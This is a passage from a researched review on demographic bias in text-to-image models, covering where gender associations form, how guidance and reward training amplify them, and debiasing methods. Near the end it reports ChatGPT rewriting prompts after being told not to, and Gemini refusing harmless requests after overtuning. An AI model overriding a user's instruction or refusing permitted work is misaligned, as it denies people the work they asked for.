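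The choice of vector mattered more than the choice of layers. When the researchers replaced the trained vector with the difference between the two prompts' features, the gender score was 0.090, slightly worse than with no steering.

Even if steering worked only at the hubs, that wouldn't show that the model learned the bias there. A steering vector can produce more male nurses by overriding an association that comes from the encoder, from other layers or from many small contributions.

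A more direct test would use only neutral prompts. Researchers could run the model on "a nurse", replace one layer's output with that layer's output for "a person", and count how many of the women become men. If the replacement had a large effect at a few layers and almost none elsewhere, those layers would be where "nurse" affects gender. To find where training stored the association, they could train one copy of a model on skewed pictures and another on balanced ones, then swap individual layers between them.

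### When is the person's gender settled?

The backbone runs many times for each image, so the association can also be traced to particular steps. *Critical windows* (2024) tested this with 200 portraits of laboratory technicians from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The experiment added noise to each finished portrait, had the model remove it, and checked whether CLIP still classified the person as the same gender. After 80 of 100 noising steps, more than 80% of the portraits kept their gender. After 84, only about half did, as expected by chance if men and women were equally common.

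The model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it gradually, and gender is mostly settled between about the 16th and 20th of 100 steps, while the image is still very noisy. This result comes from only one job and one model, but it fits the theory by Dennehy and colleagues, in which intermediate noise levels determine each group's share. Roos and colleagues saw something similar in a simpler case, handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The colour appeared early, though perhaps not at the very highest noise levels.

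In contrast, *LightFair* (2025) concludes that gender emerges late. In its example of a doctor, the figure's general shape appears first, and hair and facial features become visible only in later steps. Both findings can be correct, because a trait can be nearly certain before anyone can see it. A rough outline may already make long hair likely while noise still hides the hair.

*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) provides some evidence on newer models. At each step, it compares the model's actual change to the image with the change that would add a particular trait. For prompts about nationalities in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, age and beards took shape within the first three steps and gender at the seventh. This order is odd, because a face with a beard usually looks male. The method probably shows when the model adds most of a trait to the image, which can be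 later than the point at which the outcome becomes predictable.

The timing also varies between images. Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) showed in *Balancing Act* that a simple classifier can detect gender from the U-Net's bottleneck during generation. They sorted unfinished faces by how clearly female they were and pushed them all towards male. The ambiguous faces changed easily, but those that already looked strongly female came out distorted. If most of the random starts for "nurse" become clearly female early on, a late correction will damage many of the pictures.

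An early correction can fail because later denoising weakens it. *FairGen* (2025) found that guidance towards balance had little lasting effect when applied in the first quarter of the steps. Guidance in the last quarter made the images match their prompts less well, and the middle quarter worked best. But Chen and colleagues got large changes by steering only early in generation. The two methods alter different things in different models, so the best time to intervene may depend on the method as much as on when gender becomes fixed in the image.

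## How do guidance and other sampling settings change who appears?

Whoever runs a trained model chooses how strongly the prompt steers generation (the guidance scale), how many denoising steps to take and whether to add fresh noise along the way. Each choice can change what share of the doctors in the model's images are women. Researchers understand the effect of the guidance scale best.

### How guidance works

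Without guidance, diffusion models tend to produce incoherent images that match the prompt poorly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the reasons are unclear and that almost all modern text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance to address the problem. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*.

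The method needs a network that can also work without a prompt. During training, developers delete the label from a random fraction of the examples, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without one. *GLIDE* (2021) applied this to text by sometimes replacing the caption with an empty one. At each step of generation, the network then makes two predictions from the same noisy image, and the sampler moves further in the direction of the difference:

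guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

At a guidance scale (w) of 0, the model ignores the prompt. At 1 it uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. If adding "doctor" brings white coats and a shift towards male faces, a scale above 1 exaggerates both. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3. Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, number the scale so that 0 means no guidance, which makes their w one lower.

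In theory, the images should follow a distribution proportional to

p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

Here x is a picture, p(x) is the probability that the model produces it from an empty prompt, and p(prompt | x) measures how well the prompt fits it. By Bayes' rule, this fit is proportional to p(x | prompt) / p(x). The difference between the two predictions reflects that ratio, so the model needs no separate network to compute the fit. At w = 1 the formula reduces to p(x | prompt), the model's ordinary output. If one picture fits the prompt twice as well as another, the formula multiplies its p(x) by a factor twice as large at w = 1 and eight times as large at w = 3.

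### A worked example

Suppose that "doctor" fits every picture of a man equally well, and every picture of a woman equally well but less than it fits the men. The odds, again the number of women per man, are then

odds at w = unprompted odds × (odds at w = 1 / unprompted odds)^w

If an empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, the unprompted odds of a woman are 1. If "doctor" gives 30% women at a guidance scale of w = 1, the odds are 30/70 = 0.43. At w = 3, they fall to 0.43³ = 0.079, so women make up only 7.3% of the doctors, even with the same prompt and model weights.

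The outcome also depends on whom the model draws when it has no prompt. These are the shares of women at w = 3 for four jobs and two unprompted mixes:

| Women at w = 1 | Unprompted mix 50% women | Unprompted mix 60% women |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 92.7% | 85.0% |

Guidance exaggerates the difference between what a model generates for a prompt and what it generates for an empty one. If the unprompted mix is half women, guidance strengthens male and female majorities in jobs equally. If the unprompted mix is 60% women, a job that is 70% male rises to 96.6% male, while a job that is 70% female rises only to 85% female. An evenly split job becomes mostly male, because an even split has more men than the unprompted mix. A model that generates more women without a prompt therefore ends up generating more men when prompted with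 jobs.

Roos and colleagues saw something similar with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own background colour in 90% of the training pictures, and the colour for 9 was grey. With strong guidance, the model stopped giving 9s a grey background, even though most 9s in the training pictures had one. The researchers think guidance pushed the colours away from the average, which was grey.

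### How closely real models follow the formula

Real samplers follow the formula only approximately. Bradley and Nakkiran prove this for the two standard ones, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which doesn't. The formula describes finished pictures, but guidance combines predictions about noisy ones, and sharpening a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it afterward. In their simplest case, where a picture is a single number, the target variance at w = 3 is 0.50, but DDPM gives 0.39 and DDIM gives 0.25, so both produce less variety than the formula specifies. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that as guidance gets stronger, more samples come from the edge of what fits the prompt. Very strong guidance pushes them past that edge, which helps explain why such images look distorted.

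The worked example probably overstates how far the shares of men and women will move in a real model, though these results don't establish the size of the shift. At Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5, the same arithmetic would make 0.2% of the doctors women. But Seshadri and colleagues used that setting in their audit and found middling shares for many jobs, such as 43% women among attorneys.

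In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX-Klein-9B prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at a guidance scale of w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As the scale rose, one version took over more of the images, but some of the other survived even at high scales. They could predict which version would gain by looking at the image the model made after they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. The experiments didn't test gender or race, but they suggest that guidance can skew an even split for reasons other than the mix of images the model produces without a prompt.

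Kim and colleagues tested the whole range of guidance scales on a small model trained on digits, with red and green standing in for gender. In the training data, the share of red rose from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. With guidance off, the generated shares differed from these by about two percentage points. The gap widened as the scale rose, with about two-thirds of the increase occurring between the two lowest scales. Guidance could therefore explain some of the amplification in Stable Diffusion that differences between captions and prompts do not.

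### Why men gain more from guidance

Kim and colleagues divide a model's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. For an ordinary model, the reference scale is w = 1. In the doctor example with an even unprompted mix and an even target, model bias is 30 − 50 = −20 points, and guidance bias at w = 3 is 7.3 − 30 = −22.7 points.

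The two parts aren't independent. If retraining brought the doctors to 50% women at w = 1 and left the unprompted mix at 50%, the guidance bias would disappear too. But if the unprompted mix were 60% women, the retrained model would still draw only 31% women at w = 3. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been modified to reduce bias at a scale of 7.5. When they varied the scale from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women for a job varied by an average of 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other.

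To compare jobs held mostly by men with jobs held mostly by women, researchers tested 25 occupations with four prompt phrasings each, at a low and a high guidance scale. They checked whether stronger guidance increased the share of images showing the gender that holds most of the jobs in each occupation in the United States.

| | Men's jobs: majority grew | Average growth | Women's jobs: majority grew | Average growth |
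|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 96.2% of pairs | 18.2 points | 39.6% of pairs | 13.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% of pairs | 8.4 points | 70.8% of pairs | 5.2 points |

A pair is one job with one phrasing, and the averages cover only the pairs in which the majority grew. For FLUX.2 (the 9-billion-parameter "klein" base model), the percentages correspond to 50 of 52 pairs and 19 of 48, a gap far too large to be due to chance. For Stable Diffusion 3, they correspond to 39 of 52 and 34 of 48, which are nearly the same proportion. A few of the majorities are tiny. Women are 50.7% of American photographers, so a drop in female photographers counts as a failure to amplify even though the profession is almost evenly split.

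The worked example suggests that jobs with fewer women than the unprompted mix lose women as the guidance scale rises, while jobs with more women gain them. The crossover, the share of women at which the effect reverses, is therefore an estimate of the unprompted mix. Kim and colleagues found it at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men and changed nothing else, the crossover moved to 52% and 50%, respectively. The gap in amplification between jobs above and below the crossover shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2.

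Only the empty prompt changed, so this is good evidence that the empty prompt's lean causes part of the asymmetry. More than half of the gap remained on FLUX.2, so something else must contribute there. The result helps explain why newer models in audits exaggerate men's majorities more reliably than women's.

It is less clear why an empty prompt leans towards women, since web image collections contain more men. The training data for both models is private. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced it, in which case the correction backfired at the guidance scales people normally use. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the crossover is below 50% women, as expected for a model trained on LAION, which contains more men than women.

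The crossover may also explain some of the effect of wording. If one phrasing gives 58% women at a low guidance scale and another gives 68%, raising the scale in FLUX.2 would tend to push the first towards men and the second towards women. Kim and colleagues found jobs whose phrasings ended up on opposite sides.

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. For some jobs, it moved the share of women closer to an even split. Its effect on race was even less consistent. As the guidance scale rose on Stable Diffusion 3, the majority group's share grew and a minority's shrank in images of authors, but the reverse happened for singers and scientists.

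### When the shares stay constant

The worked example assumed that the prompt fits everyone in a group equally well. If the fit varies within a group, raising w can change the groups' shares even when their average fit is equal. Suppose "doctor" has a fit of 0.5 for every picture of a woman, 0.2 for half the pictures of men and 0.8 for the other half. The average is 0.5 for both groups, so an even unprompted mix stays even at w = 1. At w = 3, the women's weight is 0.5³ = 0.125, while the men's is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, or 0.26, so women's share drops to 32%.

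Kim and colleagues therefore require the whole distribution of fit to be the same for every group at every noise level, which is their version of Strong Demographic Parity. They prove that if this holds, the distribution in the formula has the same group shares at every guidance scale. Their proof for the images a sampler actually produces covers only an idealised case with normally distributed data.

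The condition is very strict because it covers w = 0 as well as w = 1. A prompt such as "doctor" could meet it only by producing the same mix of people as an empty prompt, which would leave no association for guidance to amplify.

An older form of guidance uses a separate classifier to estimate how well a picture matches the request, and developers can train that classifier to come close to meeting the condition. Kim and colleagues did this for a model of celebrity faces. When they asked for blond hair, the share of women varied by 39.2 points across guidance scales with an ordinary classifier and by 12.4 points with theirs. For smiling faces, the variation fell from 20.6 points to 3.5.

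Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain, so their method, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt for each job instead:

adjusted empty prompt = empty prompt + α × (direction from "female" to "male")

The direction comes from the text encoder's embeddings, and α sets the size of the shift, with negative values pointing towards "female". If "doctor" gives 30% women at w = 1, the aim is to make the empty prompt give about 30% too. The two predictions then differ less in gender, so guidance can strengthen features such as white coats without reducing the share of women as much. In the worked example, if the empty prompt gave 30% women, the doctors would stay at 30% women at every guidance scale.

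Kim and colleagues chose α by trying values until the shares at the lowest and highest scales roughly matched. They tested 33 jobs at five scales, with 300 images for each combination. On FLUX.2, the average gap between a job's highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 points to 8.4. Automatic scores for image quality and prompt matching barely changed.

However, the images remained heavily skewed. The largest deviation from an even gender split at any guidance scale fell from 44.3 percentage points to 36.0, which still means about 86% of the people shown were one gender. StayFair keeps the gender shares closer to those the model produces at low guidance, so it doesn't remove the model's own bias.

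Rahman and colleagues applied their decision rule to StayFair on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The interval for the largest gap from an even split fell from 37–47 points to 16–26 for the lawyer prompt, but only from 41–51 to 34–44 for a librarian prompt. Both prompts still failed the rule, and the result for the scientist prompt was still inconclusive.

StayFair also needs many test images to find α for each new prompt. A quicker version estimates it from ten images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the quicker version reduced the average variation from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. A bad estimate can make the skew worse.

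Another option is to give the same prompt to the model and a weakened version of it, then compare their predictions. The word "doctor" affects both predictions, so the difference between them should contain less of its association with men. Kim and colleagues tried such a method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The largest distance from an even split fell from 32.5 points under ordinary guidance to 24.8, but the images matched their prompts less well.

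### Denoising steps and fresh noise

Roos and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied guidance, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise. Their controlled datasets have a known association, so they could tell whether a model exaggerated it. Besides the coloured digits, they used a set of faces in which 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men. Their score is the share of generated pictures that match the association. If 90% of the training digits have matching backgrounds, a score above 0.90 means the model amplified the association.

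The score generally rose with guidance. It also rose with the number of steps when the sampler added fresh noise. For both the digits and the faces, the output was less skewed than the training data with a few steps and more skewed with many. In one experiment with digits, changing only the number of steps raised the score from 0.46 to 0.74, with little visible change in quality.

They then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used between 6 and 250 steps. The skew towards men rose from 0.949 to 0.987, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each setting had at least 650 usable images, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

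Poor labels are a more serious concern, because after six steps a face can still be too rough for software to classify reliably. But an automatic quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so rough faces probably don't explain the whole trend.

Roos and colleagues hypothesize that numerical error explains the difference. The equations describe a smooth path from noise to picture, which the sampler approximates in a limited number of steps. With few steps, early errors may push some images off this path, and later steps may then turn them into less common pictures, such as those of female lawyers. With many small steps, the images stay closer to the distribution the model learned. If this hypothesis is right, the result at 250 steps better reflects what the model learned, and the apparent fairness at six steps comes from numerical error.

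The small models don't fit this account well. The number of steps affected their results only when the sampler added fresh noise, but numerical error should also affect a sampler that adds none. Roos and colleagues offer a second hypothesis. Because most paths lead to the majority, fresh noise is more likely to move an image from a minority path to a majority one than the reverse, and more steps add noise more times. But the lawyer images came from a sampler without fresh noise, so this can't explain them, and the two results may have different causes.

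Fresh noise affected the background colours only when added at intermediate noise levels, while the model was determining them.

### What this means for audits

A group share belongs to a model together with its settings, so an audit should report them with the result:

P(group | prompt, model, guidance scale, sampler, number of steps)

Which settings to test depends on the question. Comparing two models at their defaults can show what typical users get, but not which network learned the stronger association, because the defaults differ and a guidance scale of 4 may not have the same effect on both models. To compare the learned associations, an auditor should also test both models at w = 1, even if the images are worse.

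If users can change the guidance scale, the auditor should test the range they are likely to choose and judge the model by its worst result, as Rahman and colleagues do. Low scales matter most for detecting guidance bias, because much of the change in who appears happens there. On FLUX.2, a test that started at a scale of 3 could miss a large part of that change.

Auditors of commercial products often can't see or change these settings, so they can measure only the combined effect of the model and its settings. Open weights may also contain the effects of guidance, because developers routinely train faster models to imitate guided ones. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the faster models inherit any systematic skew that guidance introduced. An auditor who treated such a model's output as unguided would mistake bias from the original model's guidance for bias in the model itself.

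## What does training on human preferences add?

A model trained only on web pictures learns to imitate them, including the dull and badly made ones. Many developers therefore train it further on data about which images people prefer. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through preference training, three had not, and the documentation was unclear for the other five. If people comparing two pictures of doctors pick the man slightly more often, this extra training could make the model show male doctors more often.

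### From comparisons to scores

The instructions for comparing images vary between preference datasets. Pick-a-Pic, a widely used collection, comes from a website where anonymous users type a prompt, see two images and choose the one they prefer. For the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPDv2), annotators ranked groups of images by quality and by how well they matched the prompt, giving more weight to quality. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking them.

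A reward model is a network that learns to predict these choices. It takes an image and usually a prompt, and returns a score. Developers often start from CLIP and adjust it until the images people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. A common formula links scores to choices:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people compare many pairs of equally good doctor pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and choose the man 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the man higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether an advantage comes from the doctor's gender or from sharper focus or better lighting.

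Developers use preference scores to filter training pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used a program that scored how attractive each picture was. Developers also use the scores to choose the best of several generated images to show the user. If pictures of men always scored higher than pictures of women, a system that generated both equally often and showed the best of four images would show a man 94% of the time.

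The third use is to train the generator to produce higher-scoring images. A variant called Diffusion-DPO needs no separate reward model. As *DeDPO* (2026) describes it, the generator learns directly from pairs of images, by getting better at removing noise from the preferred image than from the rejected one.

### How a small advantage grows

Training for the score alone can ruin the images, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is called β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where such training ends up if it succeeds perfectly. For two images, or two groups whose members all score the same, the result is

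new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If a model initially draws equal numbers of male and female doctors and men have the advantage of 0.20, training with β at 1 makes it draw 55% men, the same split as in the annotators' choices. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation, so the model draws 88% men at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05, even though the annotators' preference is unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that β is often as low as 0.001 for language models. At that value, a score gap of 0.1 would make one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another. Practical training presumably stops long before that point, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. As with guidance, the mix can also shift when the groups' average scores are equal, if scores vary more within one group.

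If images of men and women receive the same reward, training doesn't change the odds of generating a man rather than a woman, so any existing skew remains. Removing it requires a reward that favours the rarer group or, as in *HoloFair* (2026), a balanced mix.

### Who scores higher?

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether reward models score images differently depending on the race and gender of the people shown. They used PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic), ImageReward, HPS (trained on HPDv2), CLIP and VQAScore. The last two measure how well an image matches its prompt and use no preference data.

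The images came from three collections of matched sets, in which the pictures differ mainly in the person's race or gender. CausalFace contains plain faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in different occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of jobs and settings. The people in a set may also differ in details such as earrings or facial hair.

Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, about 27 on average named an occupation. Men's and women's faces each tended to score higher for jobs that their own gender mostly holds in the United States. Most exceptions favoured men, whose faces scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or workplace in the picture already makes it fit the job.

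HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. This held even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so it looks like a general advantage for White faces rather than a link between whiteness and good qualities. VQAScore did show such a link, ranking White people first for positive words and much lower for negative ones.

### When the score steers the picture

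Abdel Magid and colleagues then used the scores to change images. They used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the image's score without changing the generator's weights. They applied it to three models that generate an image in a single step.

For 15 jobs, researchers first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the image's score under a reward model and checked who was in the picture. With HPS as the reward model, an average of 89.2% of the non-White people changed into people the classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who started out White overwhelmingly stayed White. More than 39% of the women became men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

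If ordinary pictures behaved the same way, a model that drew 80% White people would draw about 98% after optimisation with HPS. They may not, because the starting points came from a search that had pushed the models away from their usual output, and such images might return to it under any reward. The best evidence against this explanation is that non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, so the direction of the reward evidently matters. The labels are a further weakness, because they come from CLIP, which is also the basis of HPS.

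The same method made pictures of women more sexual. The prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women doing things like eating pizza or holding a book. Under PickScore, the share of images that a classifier rated as at least mildly unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. These prompts stated the person's gender, so the result is a stereotyped depiction of a named group rather than associational bias.

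### From annotators to a video model

Unlike ReNO, which changes the starting noise, preference training changes the model's weights. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces bias through this training, from preference data through reward models to a video generator.

The first analysis used comparisons in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, annotators more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Both counts are close enough to half that they could be due to chance, especially the second. In each dataset, about 40% of the preferred images showed White people, but this indicates a preference for them only if they appeared in a smaller share of the images annotators chose from.

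Next, they had FLUX draw men and women in 42 everyday activities and scored the images against prompts that didn't mention gender. CLIP, the starting point for the reward models, scored images of women 0.07 standard deviations higher on average than images of men. After CLIP was trained on HPDv2 to produce HPSv2.0, it scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher. Since this compares the same network before and after preference training, it is good evidence that the training produced the gap.

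Finally, they tuned one video model with different rewards. Its prompts named an ethnic group but no gender, as in "an East Asian person is baking". Two of the rewards were built on purpose from millions of pairs in which the man always won or the woman always won. The shares of men below follow from the published scores:

| Reward used for tuning | Men's advantage in score (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
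|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The direction of the gap predicted the direction of the change every time, but its size was a poor predictor of how much the model changed. HPSv2.1's small advantage for women moved the model further than the much larger advantage built on purpose. Other rewards can also outweigh a gap. T2V-Turbo, a released video model trained with HPSv2.1 and two other rewards, generated 92% men, compared with 88% for its base model.

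Converted back into shares, Cai and colleagues' figures show White people in 89% of the videos before tuning with HPSv2.1 and 93% after. The paper nevertheless reports that tuning reduced the overrepresentation of White people, because its score measures the distance from an even split among only the groups that appeared. The score improved because Black and East Asian people, who had appeared in 12 of 420 videos, disappeared entirely. Tuning with HPSv2.0 or PickScore hardly changed the White share.

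The study also conflicts with *Bias at the End of the Score* on how HPS scores people of different races. In the FLUX pictures of everyday activities, both versions of HPS scored White people slightly below the average of the seven groups. The preference for White people may therefore depend on the kind of picture.

The findings from the first two stages apply directly to still images, because the preference data and reward models involve only those. The tuning findings apply only in part. Tuning raised the scores of individual frames, so the same mechanism should work on still images, but the percentages come from one video model and one training method. Tuning also made a person's apparent gender and race flicker less from frame to frame, which has no counterpart in a single image.

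### The pull of attractive faces

Some of these shifts may come from a preference for attractive faces rather than a preference about race or gender. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were photographs. Among the photographs alone, which should be of similar technical quality, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they considered more attractive. This happened even when the researchers asked about image quality, though the effect was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

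To test reward models, the team edited 100 faces along 40 traits, from bushy eyebrows to attractiveness. In four of the five models trained on human preference comparisons, attractiveness was the trait most strongly correlated with the score, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Attractiveness wasn't among the five traits most strongly correlated with the score in CLIP or LAION's aesthetic scorer, neither of which was trained on these comparisons.

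Tuning generators with these rewards made their faces more attractive, younger and more often female. In a face generator tuned with PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White. Optimising the starting noise had a similar effect. Of 300 faces optimised for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Even when PixArt-α, an open model, was given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

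Training on human preferences can also make faces more alike. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave FLUX.1-dev prompts that called for varied people and measured how similar the faces were. Training with HPSv2.1 as the reward raised the similarity from 0.280 to 0.348 with one method and 0.391 with another. When the reward also included CLIP, the similarity ended slightly below 0.280 with both methods, which supports the view that the reward caused the increase.

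A model that gives everyone smooth skin and regular features has a bias in appearance, but the share of each demographic group in its images might not change. The shares change when the faces that score as attractive are disproportionately young, female or White. Even then, the shift may apply to every prompt rather than to prompts for doctors in particular.

### New associations or stronger ones?

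The formula for the odds helps to separate a general shift from a change in what a job title adds. Suppose a model draws 75% men for "a doctor" and 50% for "a person", so the word "doctor" triples the odds of a man. If preference training then triples the odds of a woman for every prompt, the model will draw 50% men for "a doctor" and 25% for "a person". The doctors now look balanced, but the word still triples the odds of a man. In log odds, the change in what the word adds is

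(men's score advantage for "doctor" − men's score advantage for "person") / β

An advantage that is the same for every prompt cancels out when prompts are compared, but the gaps that *Bias at the End of the Score* found for jobs remain because they differ from one job to the next. Most of these gaps favor the group that is the majority in that job, and image models already exaggerate many of those majorities. Preference training with these rewards should therefore strengthen existing associations more often than it creates new ones.

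The associations can exist without preference training. Girrbach and colleagues found largely the same gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the three models on the leaderboard trained without it, as in FLUX.1. But under the formula, preference training can also create an association, because a job-specific gap can turn an even split into a skewed one, though it can't produce people whom the original model never draws.

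To settle the matter for still images, a study would need to run two versions of one text-to-image model, saved before and after preference training, on "a person" and a long list of jobs, activities and emotions, with the same seeds and guidance scale. None of these studies did this. An association that appeared only in the second version would be new, and one that appeared in both but was larger in the second would have been strengthened. If the results for every prompt, including "a person", shifted by the same factor, only the default would have changed.

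The experiment would also need a third version, trained for just as long on the same pairs but with the winner of each pair chosen at random. Any extra training can change who appears in the images, so only the difference between the second and third versions would be due to people's preferences.

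## Can the associations be removed?

Developers can reduce the share of men among generated doctors without changing what the model has learned about doctors. If a product changes "a doctor" to "a female doctor" in half of all requests, its images become more balanced, but anyone who runs the same model without the product will still get mostly men. For this reason, Smith and colleagues call such prompt changes a superficial patch. The other remedies in their survey act on the prompt's embedding, the model's weights or the denoising process. The last group includes FAIRFLOW's layer steering and StayFair's adjusted guidance.

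### Rewriting the prompt

In the system that Nizam and Davis built, the user first chooses a target. A language model then writes a version of the prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the system divides the images among the versions:

images for group i ≈ target share of group i × total images

If the target is an even split between light, medium and dark skin, each version of the prompt gets about 17 of 50 images. Nizam and Davis tested ten high-status jobs on a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. The two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% of the images to 30%, and the most common light type fell from 69% to 27%. The language model adds at most half a second per new prompt. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether the added words also changed people's clothes or surroundings.

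Naming a group in the prompt works much better than asking for fairness. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Stable Diffusion 3, generating 12 images for each of 100 jobs. Its fairness score implies that, without either change, the less common gender made up about 8% of the images on average. Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised this to 15%, while naming a gender in each prompt, in equal numbers, raised it to 37% and barely affected image quality. The figure would have been 50% if the model had followed every prompt and the classifier had labelled every face correctly, so at least one of them made errors.

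Adding words to a prompt can also overcorrect the bias. Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds demographic variations to prompts, and found dark skin in 78% of the images for high-status jobs, against a target of 33%. They think this happens because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model has learned to react strongly to one description and weakly to the other. Similarly, people are more likely to mention a mechanic's gender in a caption when the mechanic is a woman. Nizam and Davis's own system also relies on such descriptions, but it fixes the number of images per group, which limits the overcorrection.

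A more elaborate approach is to rewrite the prompt repeatedly until it passes a test. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), the system looks up the five most relevant entries in a collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures, and GPT-4o uses them to revise the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the revision for bias and inclusiveness. The system accepts the revision if it scores at least 0.75 and is close enough in meaning to the original. Otherwise, the system tries again, up to five times.

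This reduced bias on most of the eight generators tested, including GPT-Image-1, but some results got worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper attributes this to safety filters and conflicting cultural cues. Another weakness is that GPT-4o judges its own prompts without checking the images, so it may approve a prompt that sounds inclusive even if every image made from it shows the same kind of person.

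### What commercial products add

Users of a commercial product may not know that it has rewritten their prompt. According to OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites prompts before the image model receives them, partly to give the people in them specific attributes. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, could see the rewrites because OpenAI's programming interface returns the revised prompt with the image. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman with her hair in a bun. When they told the system not to modify the prompt, it still rewrote it to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

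Researchers generated 50 images for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them job titles, and labelled the people by hand. DALL-E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women made up 78% of its CEOs, 82% of its surgeons and 73% of its pilots, and the published examples of its data scientists are all women. Two versions of Stable Diffusion produced only male CEOs.

Hammad and Sowah ask whether OpenAI overcorrected. It did if the target is an even split, but the association between gender and occupation may have weakened. Women made up 82% of the doctors DALL-E 3 drew, and the paper's averages across the four models imply roughly the same share for nurses. If so, the word "doctor" no longer produced more men than "nurse" did, and the remaining bias was a general tendency to draw women.

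That tendency could come from the language model that rewrites the prompts. When Zheng and colleagues had language models invent American CEOs, most of them were women too. A language model that handles each request separately has no record of the people it has already described, so it can't keep to a quota. Rewriting may therefore replace the image model's defaults with the language model's.

Products can add other context. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Meta's Emu for images of a politician through WhatsApp, 86% of them contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian.

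In the best-known failure of this kind, Google's Gemini drew Black men as Nazi soldiers in February 2024. After a public backlash, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. It said the model had also become much more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google brought back images of people later that year with a newer image model.

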